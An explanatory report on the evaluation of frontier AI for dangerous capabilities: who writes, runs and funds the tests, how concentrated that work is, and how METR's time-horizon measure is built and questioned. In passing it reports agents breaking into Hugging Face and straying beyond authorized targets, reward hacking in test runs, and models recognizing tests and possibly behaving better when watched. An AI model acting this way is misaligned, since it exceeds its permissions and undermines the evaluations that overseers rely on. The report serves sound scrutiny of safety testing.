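# The concentration of AI safety and dangerous-capability evaluation in a few organizations

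## What these evaluations are and who takes part in them

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and sometimes let outside organizations do the same. The tests cover a fairly short list of concerns: whether a model could carry out a cyberattack with little human involvement, speed up the development of its own successors, deceive the people who are supposed to control it, or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The results influence whether a company releases a model, who can use it, and what protections it has.

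Developers test their own models, and a small group of nonprofits, specialist firms and government institutes does most of the outside testing. Whether this concentration is a problem depends partly on which job is concentrated, because writing a test, running it and acting on the result are separate jobs.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one on OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had the model attack Zero Energy, the hardest simulated corporate network it has built. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model broke in on all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. However, the model ran without its cyber safeguards, no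 security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. The result is strong evidence of the model's ability, but much weaker evidence about what a member of the public could do to a real company with the released product.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI built one after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The company gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it strays beyond its authorized target. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. *Safety by Measurement*, a review of testing methods by Grey and Segerie (2025), distinguishes capability tests, which push a model to find the upper limit of what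 it can do, from propensity tests, which measure its default behavior. A new model can look more dangerous on the first kind of test and safer on the second. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability above that of any model it had released before, but also judged it better behaved than its predecessor.

A safeguard evaluation tests the protections around a model, such as its training to refuse certain requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, has one called BioTIER, which mixes harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biology questions. A model does well if it refuses the high-risk questions and still answers the harmless ones. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of the harmless questions correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best-performing models refuse over 90%.

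Each of these tests is based on a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, what skills and resources they would have, what steps they would take, and where AI would help. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one set of questions that OpenAI used on its earlier model GPT-5 followed five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. A low score on such questions is reassuring only about attackers who would follow those stages.

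Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than without it. The comparison matters because a model can answer hard questions correctly and still add little to what a determined person could find in a library. Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers.

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance. They might connect the model to tools, train it further on the task, or take the best of many answers. If they do too little of this, their score understates the danger. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI suggested to outside testers how to get the most out of the model, while SecureBio kept control of its own methods.

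Developers publish many of the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a model and reports its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has chapters on biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, on threat models and on safeguards.

### GPT-6.2 Astra from test to release

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, all based on the same underlying model. In one, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous biology requests. Another, which OpenAI never released, had no classifiers and no biological safeguards trained into the model. The rest had all the protections of the public product.

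SecureBio had preliminary findings in four days. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, the new model scored about 61% without classifiers, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. The baseline for human experts is 21.6%. Scores on two other biology tests fell, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in ability overall. Its figures exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than what a user could get from the protected product.

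OpenAI changed the model because of a finding about refusals. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' orders, and one SecureBio test checks whether an AI agent can get dangerous material past that screening. Earlier pre-release versions of OpenAI's models had refused every request in this test, even with the classifiers off. The new one refused 2.1%. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI sent back an updated version that refused every request. Versions with production safeguards had always refused, so an ordinary user would never have encountered the gap. SecureBio argues for closing it anyway because attackers may find a way around the classifiers, and a developer may turn them off for customers it trusts.

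OpenAI sent updated release candidates on November 6, SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model with its system card on November 17. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and chemistry and AI self-improvement. In the card, OpenAI separates the evaluations it used to assess these ratings from what it labels additional informational assessments, so a test can appear in a system card without having counted toward the rating.

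### Five roles

An evaluation involves writing the test, running it, paying for the work, getting access to the model from its developer, and deciding what the score means. One organization may take on several of these tasks. In the biology testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, SecureBio ran the tests, including several of its own, while OpenAI controlled access and assigned the rating.

The organization that writes a test is often not the one that runs it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the biology tests that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 included, besides the five-stage questions, virology questions from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, laboratory-protocol questions adapted from the research organization FutureHouse, and a test of hands-on know-how from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. When several developers use the same virology test, any flaw in its questions can affect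 all of their results, even if each developer runs the test separately.

Evaluators also have to judge how to elicit a model's capabilities, which version of the model to test, and what to report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports and shows that companies present even the same test in different ways. It also shows that reporting can be uneven within a single report. For its o3 model, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable reporting criteria on one biology test and 8 of 22 on another.

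Developers, private donors or taxpayers can pay for evaluations. Several evaluators may depend on the same one or two funders, and a list of their names would not show this.

Developers decide who can test their models, except when anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). SecureBio, for example, ended its report on GPT-5.6 Sol by thanking OpenAI "for the opportunity" to test. Developers also decide how much access to give. An evaluator might get four days with a protected version, or two weeks with a version that has no safeguards, which only the developer can supply. A developer can also refuse access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described the first time that Anthropic had left the UK institute out of pre-release testing.

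The last role is deciding what a score means. For release decisions, the developer usually does this, whatever outsiders conclude. Whether 12 successful break-ins out of 12 make a model too dangerous to sell, for example, depends on how one weighs the missing defenders, the setup error and the safeguards on the public version.

Each role can be concentrated in a few people or organizations even when the others are not. If fifty organizations ran the same virology test, they would all still depend on the small group of people who wrote it. Having many different tests would also be of little use if a model's developer gave none of the testers access to it.

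### The main organizations

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for deception and for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. SecureBio, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, writes and runs biology tests. Irregular, a security company, builds cyberattack tests and works for developers. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, helped create the virology test and has produced other widely used benchmarks, which are standardized tests for comparing models. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, builds tools for finding out how models behave and why.

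The two most important government bodies in this field are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests AI models for several kinds of danger. The US center, which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department.

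The developers' own teams, such as OpenAI's Preparedness team, work with the models before anyone outside can. When the companies bring in outside evaluators, they tend to use the same organizations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK institute and by Apollo Research. Anthropic reported cyber testing of Claude Opus 5 by the UK institute, and for Claude Fable 5.1 it cited METR's findings on AI research as consistent with its own.

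### How a score becomes a release decision

Most leading developers have a written safety framework that ties test results to precautions. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most such risk management remains voluntary. In outline, a developer picks a category of harm, works out a threat model, and sets the level of ability at which the danger would become serious. It then tests the model for that ability during development. If it judges that the model has crossed the threshold, it applies stronger safeguards or holds the model back. Grey and Segerie call these checkpoints evaluation gates.

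OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, which has High and Critical levels. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, the rating means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can without human direction find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them. Because of the model's cyber abilities and its capacity to act alone, the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the model's files, monitored all of its tool use, and paused internal jobs that did not comply.

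Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy. For chemical and biological weapons, it distinguishes between CB-1 capabilities, which concern making known weapons, and CB-2 capabilities, which concern making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic reasoned that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below the line, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as before. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described its judgment that the model fell short of CB-2 as "much less clear" than for previous models.

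Evaluations sometimes lead to a restricted release. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had grown so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. By November, the company was offering one model in two forms, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable was available to everyone, with strong cyber and biology safeguards, and Mythos was available to organizations that applied and qualified.

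The developer also sets the threshold that a score has to cross, and can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold may be sensible as knowledge improves, but it means that the same score could lead to different precautions a few months apart.

Under any such framework, the stronger protections depend on someone finding the danger. Grey and Segerie point out that a test can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Developers can allow for this by treating doubt as a reason for caution. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. This approach covers only dangers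 that somebody already suspects and has tried to measure.

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's reviewers found signs that this recognition had shaped a real choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit. In the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses this figure and criticizes Anthropic for offering little estimate of how much, or in which direction, the recognition changed the model's behavior. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a reassuring score may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

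An evaluation can expose dangers it was not designed to measure. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests, which were meant to measure hacking skill.

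## How concentrated the work and its funding are

Developers carry out most of the tests that appear in their own system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, provides the fullest count. It traces the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organizations that did the work and to those organizations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, and outside organizations did the other 166 or so, a little over two per card.

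There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in different developers' model cards. Some take money from the developers whose models they help evaluate. The researchers found that a small set of foundations, companies and governments repeatedly funds these evaluators, and that the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

The comparison with chance matters because any small network looks a bit lopsided. If ten funders made thirty grants at random, one of them would probably make five or six and another only one. A standard way to allow for this is to simulate many random allocations and see how often one is as concentrated as the real network. A significant result makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the concentration is large or intended. A foundation with a billion dollars will back more evaluators than one with a million,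 even if nobody is trying to concentrate the funding.

The 68% also needs careful interpretation. Developers test a model repeatedly during training, so they would account for most of the tests even if outsiders checked every important result. And the count starts from the developers' own system cards, so it may miss tests that an evaluator runs after release and publishes on its own website. A survey that began with evaluators' publications would probably give outsiders a larger share.

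Developers don't dominate every kind of AI testing. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* reviewed 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources, and found that developers' own reporting on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs was sparse and often superficial.

### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the largest few evaluators. If five evaluators did 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10% of all outside testing, the top three would have a combined share of 80%. A field in which one evaluator did 70% and six others did 5% each would have the same top-three share, but it would depend far more on a single organization.

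The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use when they review mergers, picks up this difference. You square each percentage share and add up the squares, so that a large share weighs much more than several small ones:

40² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 2,650

The second, more lopsided field scores 5,050. A field with only one evaluator would score 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized evaluators that would produce the same score, which is about 3.8 for the first field and 2 for the second. Some researchers calculate the index from fractions instead of percentages, so it runs from 0 to 1 and the first field scores 0.265.

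US merger guidelines from 2023 treat a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The guidelines concern competition between firms, and there is no particular reason to think evaluators start missing dangers at the same point. Both measures also depend on what one counts. For example, an evaluator could run 10% of the tests, receive half of the money, and produce the only result that changes a release.

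### The evidence from general benchmarks

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, measured who writes the benchmarks that AI researchers use. They took a public registry of 248 benchmarks, of which 134 met their conditions, and gave each benchmark an "authority" score:

authority = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + GitHub stars)

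Programmers use GitHub stars to bookmark software projects. The logarithm keeps a few famous benchmarks from dominating the scores, so 1,000 citations count for about three times as much as 10, rather than a hundred times. The researchers then divided each benchmark's score equally among the institutions whose staff wrote it.

The top-ranked of 424 institutions held about 31% of all authority, the second 9.4% and the third 8.3%, so three institutions held nearly half. The top ten held more than 60%, while over 300 institutions held less than 0.1% each. Model development was less concentrated, with the most prolific developer accounting for about 17% of the models in a companion dataset. Google, Microsoft and Stanford University ranked highest on a separate measure, the number of links in the network of benchmarks, authors and institutions.

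These shares are probably rough. The researchers report a Herfindahl index of 0.042, equivalent to about 24 institutions with equal shares, which is inconsistent with a 31% share because that share alone would contribute 0.096 to the index. They also used a language model to infer each author's institution and didn't merge different names for the same institution.

Even with better figures, the study would be only indirect evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities. The registry includes only benchmarks with public data and code, but people who write hazard tests often keep the questions secret so that attackers can't learn from them and developers can't train models on them. Citations and stars measure attention from researchers and programmers, and a private test that leads a company to delay a model might have no citations. Writing a good coding benchmark also takes different people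 from writing a good test of virus work, so Google's place at the top of one list is weak evidence about the other.

The mechanism may carry over to hazard testing. Cebrian and colleagues built a simulation in which popular benchmarks attract more users and overused ones lose some of their appeal. With no new benchmarks, a single one became dominant, however strongly the simulation penalized overuse. Adding new benchmarks even at a very low rate ended that dominance. If hazard testing works similarly, the cost of writing a new test matters more than how tired people are of the old ones, and hazard tests are expensive to write.

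### Philanthropic money

One foundation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), appears repeatedly in the funding records of these organizations. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the philanthropic organization of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2024 it granted $28 million for technical AI safety, and 68% of that, about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, according to an analysis recorded in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*. It had earlier helped to start Apollo Research, one of the main evaluators of deception (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*).

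Some of this money paid for tests that governments use. Open Philanthropy lists LAB-Bench (biology questions), Cybench (hacking challenges) and METR's tasks among the tests it funded. The British and American government institutes used all three when they examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A count of evaluators would list the two governments separately, even though both used tests funded by the same foundation.

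Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and runs mathematics benchmarks, publishes enough detail about its donations to calculate how concentrated they are. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, totaling about $47.8 million. The latest, at $22.7 million, is by far the largest. All other donations with a stated amount total about $2.2 million. Coefficient Giving therefore provided about 96% of the listed total, which gives a Herfindahl index above 9,100. Epoch AI also earns money from contracts, including with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but doesn't say how much, so its dependence on one donor is somewhat lower than these figures suggest. Epoch AI doesn't mainly test dangerous capabilities, although METR hired it in 2025 to help build a software engineering benchmark.

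METR has a wider funding base. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organization RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, with about $17 million of it for METR. The Audacious Project is a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organization, that pools money from several donors. According to RAND's *Canary*, the project also has support from RAND's discretionary funds and from partners. METR now also names the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and many other supporters.

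However, METR gives no amounts for those supporters, so outsiders can't calculate an index for it. Twenty donors might give equal sums, or one might give nearly everything. Comparing evaluators is therefore awkward, because the organization that discloses most can look the most dependent. Epoch AI's 96%, for example, reflects how much it discloses as well as how it is funded.

The donors on a long list can also share backers. Epoch AI lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as separate donors, but Tallinn also backs the fund. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay critical of these arrangements, he also led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on their safety practices. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has also marked the company down three times, which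 is hard to explain as favoritism.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for weaknesses, announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its five principal supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FAR.AI says this diversified funding protects its independence. Five supporters are better than one, but three of them also fund Epoch AI, so a change of priorities at any of those three would affect both organizations.

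Redwood Research, which studies ways of keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, may show how large, irregular grants can make an organization's revenue swing. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and that Open Philanthropy had given it about $25 million over the years. These figures may exaggerate the decline, because American nonprofits often book a grant covering several years as revenue in the first year, and Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024. But its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years.

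The same essay puts Coefficient Giving's share of tracked AI safety funding at 30 to 40%. That estimate is shaky because the essay describes the underlying $336 million once as AI safety money since 2017 and elsewhere as the foundation's giving to all causes since 2011. The essay is more reliable on personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The essay reports finding no evidence that these ties influenced any grant.

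### Governments and developers as funders

Governments fund evaluation mainly through their own institutes, but they also give some money to outside evaluators. METR counts the UK AI Security Institute among its donors and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI. Private donors, in turn, pay for some of the work that a regulator needs to enforce the law. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organization, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force that tests models for manipulation on behalf of the AI Office. A second grant pays for FAR.AI's work on the same subject.

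Developers fund evaluation most directly when they commission a test of their own model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) raises the concern that a company that chooses and pays its evaluator can go elsewhere next time, so an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. One remedy it discusses is a pooled fund that companies pay into and a third party uses to pay the evaluators.

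SecureBio's case shows both the incentive to please a funder and its limits. OpenAI covered the nonprofit's costs for testing GPT-5.5 in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns roughly a quarter of the company and has almost the same board, also awarded SecureBio $17.2 million, though for a separate division that looks for disease outbreaks. While that grant was pending, SecureBio published a critical assessment of GPT-5.5. It found, among other things, that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave away the answer by answering a closely related one. An evaluator that softened its findings to please a funder would have had strong reason to soften these, though one frank report can't rule out a gradual drift toward leniency.

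*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) defines evaluator capture as the risk that dependence on developers' money makes an evaluator's results less informative. It simulates an AI market in which the evaluator becomes a company that collects fees. In 30 runs with rule-following agents, the developers' market became slightly more concentrated, by 0.041 on the Herfindahl index, though this difference could easily be chance. In two runs with language models as the agents, it became slightly less concentrated, but two runs are too few to support a conclusion.

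Developers also give money collectively through the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The fund is one of FAR.AI's five principal supporters, and the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research and SecureBio as recipients. Pooled funding weakens an evaluator's tie to any one company but not to the industry.

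METR avoids both arrangements. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, had said earlier in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the total under half of METR's funding. METR still accepts large amounts of free model use from developers, which it needs for its tests and which does not appear in lists of donations.

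Investors are a newer source of funding. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and had raised money from a group led by the venture firm 50Y. The investment is for building products that monitor AI agents, and philanthropy continues to support some of Apollo's research.

### What the counts miss

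Counts of published evaluations leave out private testing. Open Philanthropy notes that testers have privately used some of the tasks it funded, and developers run many internal tests that they never report in a system card. If most of the missing tests are internal, the true internal share is above 68%. Confidential government work would lower that share. Nobody has published a figure for the number of unpublished internal or government tests.

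Disclosure of funding is just as patchy. Epoch AI, one of the more open organizations, lists only donations of $70,000 or more and may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers give outsiders non-public access for assessments, they usually do it through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of these assessments and whether the results are published. The paper calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and an urgent search for other ways to fund assessments.

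These figures also don't show who controls access to computing power and models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) rates the independence of ten African evaluation projects. A team that controls the design and publication of its work still gets only a "partial" rating if someone else can withdraw the computing power or model access it relies on. By that standard, many evaluators that look independent based on their funders, including METR, would drop a level.

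Finally, a tally of evaluations counts each one once, whether it is one of twenty routine checks or the test on which a release depends. SecureBio found a small refusal gap in GPT-6.2 Astra that led OpenAI to change the model, but that evaluation would add no more to the tally than a biology test that produced the expected score. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that one leading developer's only reported tests for deception and scheming came from Apollo Research. Apollo could have run a tiny share of that developer's evaluations and still have provided all the outside evidence on deception.

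## METR and the measurement of how long AI systems can work alone

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which rates an AI model by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR defines a task's length as roughly how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The measure matters for safety because a model that can finish long, complex projects without help might be able to develop weapons or keep copies of itself running outside human control.

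The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can run unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the harder ones, rewriting a financial program to run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

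METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeeded in one, two and four hours, the task would count as two hours long. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

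p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose an agent passes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. Under the formula, the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the task length rises. The odds are therefore even at the midpoint between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, so the agent's time horizon is √(0.5 × 8) = 2 hours. The odds fell 16-fold while the length rose 16-fold, so β is 1 and the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t). The agent should pass about 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

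The same curve gives this agent an 80% time horizon of half an hour, four times shorter than its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

A 50% horizon is an average over tasks that can differ a lot. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

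### The November 2026 results

In March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, which is growth of a little over threefold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. It reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

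These capabilities are also getting harder to measure, as the full title of their report says. One reason is that there are too few tasks that the best models fail. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. If a model passes nearly everything, many curves fit the results about equally well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher described 19 software tasks that each take a person more than eight hours. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

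The same researcher no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. The 27-hour result puts the best public models just past 24 hours, though it comes from different tasks.

METR runs more than a thousand attempts per model, and its staff check suspicious ones for reward hacking, in which a model passes without properly doing the task. This takes at least one or two weeks, so METR doesn't measure every important model. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon.

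The hardest abilities to measure are those that a program can't score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff didn't consider any of them useful. They did see progress, from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. These scores also depend on the opinions of METR's own staff, whereas an outsider with the data can recalculate a time horizon.

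### Who relies on the measure

METR lists 15 reports on the autonomous abilities of particular models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It wrote 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic, and says the developers discuss these evaluations in their system cards. The other three reports cover Chinese models, which METR evaluated without the developers' involvement.

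Developers also use human working time to define their own goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". Part of its definition is that the system can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Government officials work closely with METR. It partners with the UK AI Security Institute, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST. At least one government unit uses Hawk, METR's software for running large-scale evaluations. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for non-specialists, describes the time-horizon graph as a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. None of this shows that a government has based a decision on a particular time horizon.

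METR in turn depends on government software. In January 2026 it announced that it had moved its evaluations from its own software to Inspect, which the UK institute develops. The change slightly affected the results. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and two of the five models compared did significantly better with the old software. Any undiscovered flaw in Inspect could affect both METR's results and the institute's.

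Forecasters may rely on the time horizon most of all. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI, called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said the technology world can seem fixated on each update to METR's graph.

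This reliance makes it easy to count the same evidence more than once. A system card, an international report and a forecast might all rely on one nonprofit's couple of hundred tasks when they describe rapidly growing autonomy. Someone who reads all three might conclude that three independent sources agree.

### How far off the numbers could be

In its January 2026 update, METR expanded its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. It had human timings for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

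The attempts METR has recorded also leave room for error. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts on the groups of longer tasks, and METR left the failures out of its time estimates. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes that person more than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that accounting for failures would raise time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

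However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If METR underestimated the length of every task by half, correcting the error would double every model's horizon and leave the growth rate the same. The growth rate would change if the errors were concentrated in long tasks, because these mainly affect recent models. A horizon that grows from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months doubles a little under five times, or about once every 4.2 months. A twofold error in the long tasks alone would add or remove one doubling, which would change the average doubling time to about 3.5 or 5.3 months. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which METR's public data can't confirm or rule out.

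The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, METR's January update shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, mostly because the new mix of tasks lowered the horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. METR considers the new set better, but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and that the new set may measure a slightly different trend.

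A small set of tasks is also easier to train for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has published descriptions of many of its tasks, and that only about 14 of the tasks used for the graph took between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, an important range for the leading models at the time. Most tasks of that length were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering, for which developers can easily create or buy similar training material. Training on such material could inflate a company's score without any cheating, since companies have good commercial reasons to train models on this kind of work anyway.

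In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, question whether equal steps on the graph represent equal progress. They reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems without assuming METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this range between GPT-4, at under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour. Some of the rapid growth in that period may be an effect of the tasks, but this can't explain the growth since then. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no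 measure of AI ability has a true scale, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, so no graph can establish that ability itself is growing exponentially.

The shape of the curve matters most for reliability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether success declines with task length the way radioactive material decays over time. This would happen if an agent had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then pass 6% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 20% in the earlier example, and would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of under two minutes. METR can't check the two-minute figure directly because, by its own estimate, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

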